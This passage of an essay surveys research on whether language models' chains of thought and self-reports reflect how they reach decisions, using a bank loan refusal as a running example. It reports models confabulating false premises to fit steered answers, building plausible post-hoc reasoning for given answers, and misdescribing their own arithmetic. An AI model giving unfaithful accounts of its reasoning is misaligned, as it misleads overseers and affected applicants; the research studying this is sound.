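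In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, throughout their chains of thought. At each point they tried to predict the final answer with a probe, by making the model answer immediately, and by having another language model read the text so far. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, well before the other language model could predict the answer from the text. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe had assigned more than 90% probability to one answer before the first sentence, and its confidence did not change.

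On GPQA Diamond, all three predictions began near chance. For DeepSeek-R1 they then improved at almost the same rate, so the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model reached it. The researchers measured the gap between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement, where zero means the rates were equal. For DeepSeek-R1 the gap fell from 0.417 on MMLU to 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so its text lagged behind even on hard questions.

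Expressions of doubt were partly genuine. In responses to MMLU questions where the probe stayed above 90% throughout, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation in 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in its other responses. Seeing the model reconsider is therefore some evidence that it was uncertain, though not proof.

A probe can show that activations contain enough information to predict the answer, but not that the model has already decided or that it uses this information. Someone who knows a loan officer well might predict his decision from the file before he has thought about it. Jia and Mu found that they could often predict from activations whether a model would follow an altered step, but pushing the activations in the corresponding direction usually didn't change what the model did.

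An early answer may also have good grounds. Cox and colleagues think their probes detect general concepts such as "implausible" rather than a stored "yes" or "no". A probe for refusals might similarly detect that an applicant is heavily in debt, which is a relevant reason to refuse whether or not the model has written it down.

### Pushing the model towards an answer

To test whether the direction w affected the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w (αw) to the activations at every token after the prompt. A positive α pushed the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". For comparison, they added vectors of the same size in random directions at right angles to w. Adding αw reversed more answers than the random vectors did in every combination of model and task, and the difference was especially large for the two biggest models.

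The reasoning often changed along with the answer. In one case, a model that had correctly answered a question about sport switched to "yes" and wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The researchers call this confabulation, in which the text supports the new answer with false premises. In other cases, the premises remained true but the answer no longer followed from them. With stronger pushes, the reasoning more often had both faults.

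The confabulations show that a model can produce an argument to fit a conclusion imposed on it, but not how often this happens without steering. They also do not prove that the researchers changed an answer settled in advance, because the steering continued while the model wrote the answer and may have affected that word directly. Cox and colleagues suggest stopping the steering before the answer to separate these two possibilities. Steering had little effect when they tried it on one reasoning model.

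There is some evidence that models do the same without being induced to. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the model had constructed a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given, and this was not apparent from the text alone.

### The commitment boundary

A model that needs its reasoning may not need all of it. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentence at which the answer settles. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence in turn, made the model answer immediately and recorded p(i), its confidence in the answer it gave after sentence i. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, p(i) − p(i − 1), the commitment boundary.

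If the bank's model wrote five sentences, its confidence might start at 0.30 and then be 0.32, 0.35, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.95 after successive sentences. The third sentence would be the boundary, and the last two would make almost no difference. The real data often showed one large rise like this. For one model on competition mathematics, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

The researchers tested three reasoning models on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA Diamond. Gemma 4 usually reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its chain of thought, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The text after the boundary often contained hedging and rechecking. In the text before it, models sometimes strongly favoured one answer and then switched to another, so the early part could include real revisions.

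Scalena and colleagues also changed some of the numbers that gpt-oss-20b had written while solving problems from a difficult mathematics competition. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and discarded the text after it, the answer stayed the same in 61% of the runs. When they kept the text before the boundary intact and changed 20% of the numbers after it, the answer stayed the same in 95%. Changing half the numbers lowered these figures to 27% and 72%, respectively.

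Heavily corrupting the later text changed more than a quarter of the answers, so that text had some effect. A step can also be real reasoning without changing the answer. A clerk who adds up a column twice and gets the same total has checked it, and would have corrected the total if the second sum had been different. Deleting a check that found no error therefore cannot show whether the check would have corrected one. Scalena and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that the later text has no function.

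### Why difficulty matters

A network can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. That may be enough to answer an easy question immediately, but on a hard one the model can write down an intermediate result and use it as input for the next step, much as a person uses scratch paper. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that Levy and colleagues propose regarding chains of thought this way, as an external record of a computation instead of a message. It also cites a finding by Emmons and colleagues that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

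This would explain why probes did worst on logical deduction, why Gemma followed more errors in multi-step arithmetic, and why DeepSeek-R1's text indicated its answer about as early as its probe did on graduate-level science. It also fits Boppana and colleagues' finding that they could predict the answers of large DeepSeek models to MMLU questions earlier than those of small ones, since the same questions were presumably harder for the small models.

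Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the boundary depended more on the model's family than on the task, which appears to conflict with Boppana and colleagues' results. However, Scalena and colleagues kept only chains of thought for questions the model had answered wrongly without reasoning. This excluded the questions a model could answer immediately, where Boppana and colleagues had found the widest gap between text and activations. Difficulty may largely determine whether a model needs its reasoning, while the model's family may affect how much it writes afterwards.

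Training also seems to matter. *One Faithful Pass* describes another study in which models trained for reasoning depended more on their written steps, while larger models without this training tended to bypass theirs.

### Giving the reasoning to another model

A model's written reasoning might be a good argument even if the model did not need it. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) removed any statement of the answer from one model's chain of thought and gave the rest to other models in place of their own. On medical calculation questions, this raised the rate at which models agreed with each other from 25% to as much as 66%.

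The models also agreed on wrong answers. Chains of thought from the smallest model, which was right only 14% of the time, reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 43% to 24%. Those from GPT-OSS-20B raised the accuracy of a smaller model, OpenThinker-7B, from 24% to 44%. The text clearly led the models that read it to a particular answer, whether or not that answer was right.

Pal and colleagues also had 15 researchers in computing and healthcare rate chains of thought produced by four methods. The raters tended to prefer those that made models agree, though four methods are too few to establish a general rule. Several models and a bank's own staff might therefore accept an argument for refusing the applicant even though the argument had no influence on the original refusal. Pal and colleagues treat this kind of agreement as separate from faithfulness.

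### When the steps are the basis

A chain of thought can identify the real basis for refusing the applicant even if the model never used the text, because the reason that might support the refusal is her debt rather than a sentence about it. Suppose the model writes that her debts were the problem. If it would have approved her with smaller debts and refused her wherever she lived, it has named the right reason, whether or not deleting that sentence would have changed the decision. The same sentence is a rationalization if her postcode determined the decision.

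Her application is probably easy enough for the model to decide without written reasoning. Given a low income and high debts, a model can favour a refusal before it generates any text, so the bank should not assume that the reasoning produced the decision. It could check by running the model repeatedly, with and without the chain of thought, on copies of the file with different debts, a different postcode or no note from the manager. These tests are more informative than asking the model afterwards what it relied on, which raises the separate problem of whether a model can accurately report how it reached a decision.

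There is stronger reason to treat the written reasoning as the basis for a decision when the model could not have decided without it. Suppose the model has to work through a year of bank statements, add up the applicant's repayments to six lenders and compare the total with her income. If it cannot do this without writing down the subtotals, and changing a subtotal changes the decision in the way the arithmetic requires, then the refusal is based on those steps.

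A decision that follows from the model's written steps may still be wrong. Jia and Mu's results suggest that models are most likely to follow their written steps on tasks where they make the most mistakes, so a model can refuse an application because of a wrong subtotal. But the error would then appear in the written reasoning, and an applicant who received the full text could find it, for example by noticing a loan that the model had counted twice.

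## Whether a model can report its own reasons

The bank could also ask the model what it based the refusal on. A loan officer would be expected to answer this question, and a demanding internalist would say that he is justified only if he can tell by reflection what his reasons were. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, similarly defines reflective knowledge as a true belief together with access to well-grounded reasons for it. Hila argues that language models come close to reliabilist justification but lack the reflective kind. They reliably pass on information, but people had already worked out the reasons for it.

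That description fits a model that states the capital of France, but it fits a lending decision less well, because nobody had worked out whether an applicant should get a loan before the model read her file. If the model has reasons for refusing her, experiments may be able to show whether it can report them.

### What would count as access

Suppose the model's explanation for refusing her is that her debts were too high. The explanation could be true even if the model has no access to its reasons. High debt is an obvious reason to refuse someone, and a stranger who had read her file but knew nothing about the model would probably have guessed it.

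In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets four conditions for a report to count as introspective. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning it would have been different if the internal state had been different. The state must affect the report internally, not just through conclusions the model draws from what it has already written. The report must also come from the model's representation of that state. For example, if researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and continue with "love" without having registered anything about its own thinking.

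Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, say introspection requires privileged access, meaning that the report depends on something nobody could recover from the input alone. They also require what they call second-order computation, in which the model represents its own states as well as using them. A program that labels film reviews as positive or negative uses its internal states, but nobody thinks it is introspecting. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong notion of introspection. Some philosophers think people know their own minds through the same inferences they make about others, and that view sets an easier standard.

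The applicant has most reason to care about accuracy and grounding. She wants the model's output to give "debt" as the reason only if debt determined the decision, and "postcode" if her postcode did. An internalist has more reason to ask how the model produced its answer.

### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses parallel paths. One estimates the total at roughly 92. Another handles only the last digits and determines that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the model's answer. When the researchers asked the model how it had got this answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

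The model's explanation correctly shows that 36 plus 59 is 95, but it is a false report of how the model did the sum. The model probably learned to add and to describe addition separately. Training rewarded it for correct totals, however it calculated them, while it learned to describe addition from text in which people explain the school method. Anyone who knew the school method could have given the same description without knowing anything about the model.

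The question "How did you get that?" was also ambiguous, since it can be a request to show that the answer is right. A person who knew the total by heart might also reply by describing how to carry the 1. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her could likewise get an argument for the refusal when she wanted to know what had caused it.

One arithmetic problem does not show how often models misreport their workings. Lindsey accepts that they sometimes do, but points out that they might introspect accurately at other times.

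### Predicting its own answers

Researchers can test whether a model has privileged access to itself by comparing its predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict their own behaviour, for example what the second character of their answer would be if asked to continue a list of animals. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour and trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same examples. On new sets of questions, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the gap, because its accuracy levelled off at about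 35%.

The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, without asking it anything about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its reply to "Near the summits of Mount" may internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". In the same way, the bank's model could run through a decision internally and predict that it would refuse the applicant. It could make this prediction without identifying the reasons for the refusal, just as a loan officer can imagine a file and tell that he would turn it down without knowing why.

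*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models trained on different data may differ in ways that help each predict itself better than the other can, even without introspection. Testing each model on predicting both itself and the other shows that this advantage does not come from one model being more capable, but it does not answer the objection.

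The advantage also disappeared on the task most relevant to the bank. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether Llama would change its answers in response to hints or to questions such as "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. If the applicant's file contains a note from the branch manager, another model might therefore be as good as the model itself at predicting whether the note would change its decision.

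*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduced a benchmark designed to exclude inferences that an outsider could make. It reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, the tendencies that determine their outputs, although success on one task does not necessarily carry over to another. This too is mainly knowledge of what a model would do.

Plunkett and colleagues came closer to asking models for their reasons, in an experiment that Singh and colleagues describe. They trained models to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different features, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from common sense. But Plunkett and colleagues note that the models might have stored a fact about themselves instead of observing their decisions as they made them. Similarly, a loan officer who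 knows that his bank counts debt twice as heavily as income may assume that he followed the policy, even on a day when he did not.

### Reporting a planted concept

A model's report about its internal state is hard to check without knowing what that state was, so Lindsey planted a known concept for the model to report. He recorded a model's activations in response to prompts such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for prompts about other words, which left a pattern that represented dust. He then told the model that someone might have injected a thought into its network, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything.

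A trial succeeded only if the model said it had detected a thought before naming it, and then named the right one. This order prevented the model from discovering the concept by reading its own answer. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It never falsely claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials where Lindsey had injected nothing. Injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions did not make the model more likely to say "yes", so the patterns had not simply made it agreeable.

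The failures are as relevant to the bank as the successes. In one trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean" into the model, which responded that it noticed nothing, then wrote that the ocean was calm. The concept had affected the model's output, but the model did not report it. A postcode could also affect a refusal without the model reporting it.

Lindsey also tested whether models can tell which outputs they intended. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model called it an accident. But when he also added the pattern for bread to the model's activations before the word appeared, it accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that its answer depended on its earlier activations as well as the text. Someone who alters those activations can therefore get the model to claim a choice it did not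 make.

Other researchers have since found similar abilities in models that anyone can download. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Vogel reproduced the detection result in a Qwen model, and that Rivera and Africa trained models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy. Those models correctly named up to 71.2% of concepts that had not appeared in their training, and gave no false alarms. Singh and colleagues caution that such training may build a detector for this one task instead of revealing a general ability.

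Singh and colleagues also question what the models detect. In Lindsey's trials, a model's state was unusual whenever someone had altered its activations, and only then, so a model that could recognise only the unusual state would have done equally well. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations. Four downloadable models often reported an injection in these trials, even when told to distinguish the two situations. Lindsey's Claude models might do better, but Singh and colleagues could not test them because outsiders don't have the same access to them. Lederman and Mahowald have separately argued that models can detect that something is wrong but cannot identify the injected concept. A model with only that ability might alert the bank to an unusual decision without identifying whether debt or postcode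 was responsible.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues about which of two sources of information a model relies on. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had given models prompts that contradicted known facts, such as one naming Rome as the capital of France. They measured how strongly each model's activations favoured the fact or the contradiction and sorted the results into three groups. They then showed the model some examples and asked it to predict the group. The table compares the models' accuracy with that of simple classifiers given only the numerical codes for two words, such as "France" and "Rome".

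| | Llama 3 70B | Classifier for Llama | Gemma 3 27B | Classifier for Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the known fact | 46% | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Strength of the contradiction | 54% | 55% | 42% | 50% |

Without access to the models' later computations, the classifiers did at least as well as the models. The models might still have been introspecting, but the models' scores are not evidence of it.

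### What a model can put into words

A model may be able to report some of its internal states but not others. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic proposed a way to tell them apart in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for patterns in the activations that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later. For each layer of the network, they calculated

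J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer),

where h(layer) stands for the activations at that layer and h(final) for those just before the output. The derivative measures how much a small change at the layer affects the final activations, at the same point in the text or later. By averaging over 1,000 prompts, the researchers could find words the model was generally ready to say, as opposed to words that only one context called for. They named the part of the activations made up of these patterns the J-space.

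In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active before the model answered, and when they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". They also split the model's representations of such concepts into a J-space part, which typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

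The J-space also contributes to some reasoning. When the model completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" was active in the J-space although the word appeared nowhere in the text. Replacing "spider" with "ant" there changed the answer from 8 to 6. The answer therefore depended on something the model could put into words.

Other processing bypasses the J-space. When the model continued a passage whose lines were of similar length, it ended its own lines in about the right place. No numbers were active in the J-space while it read the passage, and a swap of any number in the forties for one in the sixties did not change where its lines ended. Numbers did appear there when the model was asked how long a line was. It answered 46, and the same swap changed its answer to 65.

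The model used line length to decide where to end its lines and could state the length when asked, but its answer depended on a different representation from the one it used to break lines. A lending model might likewise be able to state an applicant's postcode but not accurately report whether the postcode influenced the refusal.

A concept can also be available for a model to report without influencing its output. The pattern for "Spanish" was active as the model continued a Spanish passage, but the model kept writing in Spanish when researchers replaced that pattern with "French". The same swap changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for a famous author in the passage's language. If "debt" were active while the bank's model read the applicant's file, the model might mention her debts because that concept was active, even though it had refused her for another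 reason.

The method identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token, so a concept it misses may still be reportable. Outsiders have begun to try the method, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on an open model.

### Training models to name what influenced them

Ordinary training does little to make a model's account of its decisions accurate, so training aimed at accuracy might help. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried this on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The method has five steps:

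1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers add something to the question and have the model answer again. The addition is either a stray word, such as "secretly", or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". If the answer changes, they label the addition influential.
3. In a separate session, the model receives the altered question and its own answer, and writes an explanation.
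4. The explanation earns a reward of 1 if it mentions an influential addition or leaves out one that made no difference. Otherwise it earns 0.
5. The researchers compare 16 explanations of each answer and adjust the model to make the better-rewarded kind more likely.

They measured faithfulness by the correlation between influence and mention across a whole set of questions. If *a* is the number of influential additions that the model mentions, *b* the number it omits, *c* the number of harmless additions that it mentions and *d* the number it omits, the correlation is

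φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

Suppose the bank adds a manager's note to 100 files and the note changes the model's decision in 50 of them. If the model mentions the note in 40 of those 50 cases and in 10 of the other 50, φ is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / 2,500, or 0.6. If it mentioned the note equally often in both groups, φ would be zero, so a model cannot get a high score by mentioning everything.

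The table gives φ before and after training. "New datasets" contained kinds of question that the models had not met in training.

| | Familiar datasets, before | Familiar datasets, after | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stray words | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, stray words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
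| Qwen, opinions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

Training helped with both kinds of addition on familiar datasets, but only training on opinions clearly carried over to new datasets. Training on one kind helped little with the other. Cheah and colleagues write that Llama scored 0.178 on opinions after training on stray words, and take this as a hint that it had learned a general rule. However, their results table gives 0.178 for a model trained on opinions and tested on stray words, and only 0.057 for the reverse.

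The researchers also trained models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an addition had changed their answer. On familiar datasets, this raised Qwen's correlation for stray words from 0.24 to 0.55. But when these models explained their answers, they still did not mention the influences they had learned to detect, which suggests that detecting an influence and disclosing it need separate training.

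The gains may be smaller than they look. Cheah and colleagues labelled the additions using the models' behaviour before training, and acknowledge that some of the improvement could come from changes in the models' decisions. They also counted mentions by looking for forms of the added word. In one example, Qwen's original explanation received no credit for discussing the idea of smiling, while a trained version received credit for using the added word, "smilingly". In another, "tutorially" had changed the answer, and a trained Llama received full credit for an explanation that used the word in passing without indicating that it mattered.

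Success also does not show that the models had privileged access. A model could learn which opinions usually influence models like itself, and Cheah and colleagues did not check whether an outsider with the same training would do as well. Binder and colleagues' result on hints suggests that it might. A lack of privileged access would trouble an internalist more than it would trouble the applicant. If the model reliably told her when the manager's note had changed the decision, she could use that to complain, even if the model had worked it out as an outsider would.

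### Whether people do any better

People also misreport their reasons. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson assembled the classic evidence in 1977. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the researchers asked about it.

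Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often answer such questions from general beliefs about what affects a choice, which an onlooker could apply just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this the same year, much as Binder and colleagues later tested models. Students read a file about a woman applying for a job, in which details such as her looks and academic record varied from reader to reader. They then reported how each detail had affected their judgements of her. For most judgements, though not those of her intelligence, their reports were no more accurate than the guesses of people who had not read the file.

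In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated a more striking failure, which they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time, and about a quarter when the researchers included suspicions voiced later. Many gave reasons for the choice they had not made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none. His mistake resembles that of Lindsey's model, which accepted "bread" as its own word after someone had tampered with the evidence.

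These experiments show that a sincere and fluent answer is weak evidence of access to one's own reasons, in people as well as machines. They do not establish that loan officers are usually wrong about why they refuse people. The stockings were identical, so the shoppers had no good reason for their choice, and choosing between the faces was a matter of taste. A loan officer who works out a debt ratio, compares it with a written limit and refuses the loan has deliberate steps to remember. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know things about themselves that observers do not, such as what they are attending to and what they plan to do.

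### Whether to demand more of machines

In 2019, Zerilli and three colleagues argued that people who demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers risk applying a double standard. Zerilli also uses this comparison between algorithms and people to defend post-hoc explanations. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a double standard is sometimes right, and described two kinds of situation in which algorithms should have to meet a higher standard than people.

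The experiments on people partly support Zerilli and colleagues. If a decision is justified only when the decider can accurately report its basis, many ordinary human decisions are unjustified, which suggests that the requirement is too strict. But relaxing it does not justify the model's refusal of the applicant, because a human officer's mistake about his own reasons has no bearing on whether her debts were grounds to refuse her.

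There are also practical reasons to hold a model to a higher standard than a loan officer. Banks know from long experience how officers go wrong, for instance by favouring people like themselves, but a model may respond to something nobody would think to look for. A bank may also use one model for every application, so a hidden influence that affects one applicant can affect thousands. And the bank can test a model by rerunning it on altered copies of a file, which wouldn't work with an officer, who would soon recognise the applicant.

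The higher standard could backfire if the bank in response returned the decision to an officer whose reports were no more accurate and much harder to check. It would be better to compare the model and the officer by testing, as far as possible, how well their stated reasons match what changes their decisions.

Hila allows that people who lack access to the reasons for a claim may rely on its source, provided they consistently evaluate how reliable it is. The bank could do this with the model's reports by changing whatever factors a report lists and checking whether the decision changes. Even a model that scored 0.6 in the example of the manager's note would be wrong about the note in 20 of the 100 files, so the bank would still need to run the test on the applicant's own file before telling her why it refused her.

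## Tentative knowledge and revising a decision

Running the model on altered copies of the applicant's file can show what the refusal depended on, but only for the evidence the bank had when it refused her. Suppose she then sends a letter in which her employer states that the bank recorded her income wrongly. A bank that holds its view of her tentatively will reconsider the decision.

Willingness to revise also affects whether the refusal was properly based on the record. On the dispositional account of basing, if the bank would refuse her however wrong the record turned out to be, the refusal was never based on it. A bank willing to revise its decision may have been justified until the letter arrived, since nobody had reason to doubt the figures, but it loses that justification if it ignores the letter.

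### Two kinds of defeater

Philosophers call new information a defeater if it removes or weakens the support that a reason gives to a conclusion. John Pollock distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason for the opposite conclusion. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the original reason supports the conclusion, but it does not support the opposite one. In Pollock's usual example of undercutting, someone sees an object that looks red and then learns that a red light is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its appearance is no longer evidence that it is.

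The applicant could offer a rebutting defeater by proving that she repaid two larger loans on time while earning no more than she does now. Her low income and high debts would still count against her, and the bank would have to weigh them against her repayment history. She could offer an undercutting defeater by showing that the bank had confused her with someone of the same name. The recorded income would then no longer be evidence of what she earns. This would remove a reason to refuse her, but the bank would still have no new reason to approve her, so it would need to find out her actual income.

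### How a truth maintenance system withdraws a conclusion

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, which he described in 1979, recorded another program's reasons so that it could withdraw conclusions when those reasons failed. It labelled each statement "in" if it currently had a valid reason to hold it and "out" if it had none. A statement that is out is not necessarily false. In the loan case, the system would work as follows:

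1. It stores each statement with its justifications. A justification lists the statements that must be in and those that must be out.
2. It counts a justification as valid if both lists are satisfied, and labels a statement "in" if at least one of its justifications is valid.
3. "Refuse" requires "low income" (meaning that her record shows one) and "high debt" to be in, and "income record is mistaken" to be out. Nobody has questioned the record, so "refuse" is in.
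4. The employer's letter arrives and gives "income record is mistaken" a valid justification, so that statement comes in.
5. The system follows the stored links to every statement whose support depended on the change.
6. It checks each of these for another valid justification, ignoring any that lead back in a circle to the statement itself. Statements without one go out.

| Statement | Must be in | Must be out | Before the letter | After the letter |
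|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | (entered from the record) | | In | In |
| High debt | (entered from the record) | | In | In |
| Income record is mistaken | Employer's letter | | Out | In |
| Refuse | Low income, high debt | Income record is mistaken | In | Out |
| Report the refusal to the credit agency | Refuse | | In | Out |
| Offer debt advice | High debt | | In | In |

The system withdraws the refusal and the plan to report it, but keeps the offer of debt advice, which never depended on her income. It also keeps the justification for "refuse". If the bank discovers that the letter is a forgery, "income record is mistaken" goes out and the system restores the refusal without deriving it again. If the bank has already reported the refusal, though, changing a label does not retract the report.

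The employer's letter acts as an undercutting defeater. Rebutting defeaters are harder for the system to handle. For example, proof that she repaid larger loans would support a separate statement, "approve", which contradicts "refuse". The system can trace the contradiction back to the assumptions behind it, but the links do not show which assumption is weakest.

As Fu (1988) notes in *Truth Maintenance Under Uncertainty*, Doyle's system resolves inconsistencies by changing as few beliefs as possible, but it does not represent uncertainty, so a letter that is probably genuine has to count fully or not at all. Craddock and Browse (1986), in *Reasoning with Uncertain Knowledge*, describe a network in which beliefs and the links between them have strengths. In their example, liking psychology is a reason to like computing, because computing may help to model the mind. If computing turns out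 not to help, the link weakens. In the same way, growing doubt about the applicant's record could weaken the link between her recorded income and the refusal. However, their formula takes a weighted average of the reasons, so weakening one of two reasons that agree can leave belief in the conclusion as strong as before.

### What a trained network lacks

Fu observes that a rule-based system holds its knowledge in rules, whereas a neural network holds it in connections and their weights. A network therefore has no list of the conclusions that depend on an applicant's income. A bank can still correct the income figure and run its classifier again, but only if it knows the right figure.

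If the bank knows only that the applicant's recorded income is unreliable, it could average her score over the possibilities. Program A, the example used earlier for LIME and SHAP, gives her a refusal score of 0.9 if her income is low and 0.4 if it is comfortable. If *p* is the probability that her income is low, her average score is 0.4 + 0.5*p*. The bank refuses anyone who scores 0.45 or more, so it would refuse her if there were at least a 10% chance that her income was low. The program cannot supply *p*, and rerunning it would not alert anyone that the report to the credit agency now lacks support.

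A language model can read the employer's letter along with the file, but it has no stored links to ensure that every conclusion drawn from the old figure changes. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) adjusted a small model's weights until it reversed its verdict on one factual claim at a time, then checked its verdicts on about 10,000 others. For 5% of the targeted claims, the adjustment reversed more than 390 other verdicts, and the researchers could see no reason why some changed and others did not.

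The models' beliefs were also only partly consistent. When a model correctly accepted a statement such as "a viper is a vertebrate", it was right 86% of the time about a consequence such as "a viper has a brain". But when a model rejected the consequence, it also rejected the original statement, as logic requires, only 16.5% of the time. These models had about 100 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of current ones, and editing weights differs from giving a model new evidence to read. The results illustrate what can happen when a model has no record of which beliefs depend on which, but they do not measure how today's models behave.

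### Confidence and knowing when to abstain

Learned systems do have something that Doyle's lacked, a degree of confidence in each answer. This is useful only if it matches how often the system is right. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. Researchers commonly measure the mismatch by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and calculating

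calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

If a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), and gives 40 with 70% confidence and gets 28 right (70%), its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

Developers can often reduce this error without retraining the model. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, *x*, and converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

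confidence = exp(x/τ) / Σ exp(x/τ),

where the sum covers all the options. Raising τ, called the temperature, makes the probabilities less extreme. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found that a temperature of 3.3 worked best for Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, on two-way questions about the latitudes of cities. If the scores for the two options differ by 4.6, the model's confidence is 99% at a temperature of 1 but only 80% at 3.3. Even after this correction, the calibration error was 0.09.

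Calibration is not enough by itself. If 10% of borrowers default, a program that assigns every applicant a 10% chance of default is perfectly calibrated, but it does not distinguish between applicants, and its estimates would never change with new evidence about them.

A single probability also doesn't show what kind of uncertainty the model has. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) separates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness that more data would not remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited or biased training data. Its networks can assign belief to a set of outcomes as well as to single ones. Suppose such a network gives 0.48 to "repays", 0.48 to "defaults" and 0.04 to "one or the other". The probability of default is then between 0.48 and 0.52. If the network gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 instead, the probability is between 0.1 and 0.9. An ordinary network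 might give 50% in both cases, although further investigation is much more likely to help in the second.

A system that is too uncertain can abstain, as the neighbour method does when it answers "I don't know". The right threshold depends on the consequences. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, and abstaining does neither, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran et al., 2026) investigated whether models use their confidence in this way. Boosting the signals of confidence in the models' activations made them abstain less often, and suppressing those signals made them abstain more often. The confidence that models stated in words also predicted whether they would abstain, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

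Stated confidence may still be a poor guide to action. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026), a paper about agents that believe things against their own better judgement, cites a study by Wang and colleagues. In that study, models' stated confidence did not guide their decisions to abstain, even when the penalties for mistakes made abstaining the best choice. The two findings are compatible, because a model may abstain more often when it states low confidence and still not abstain often enough.

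### How far confidence should fall

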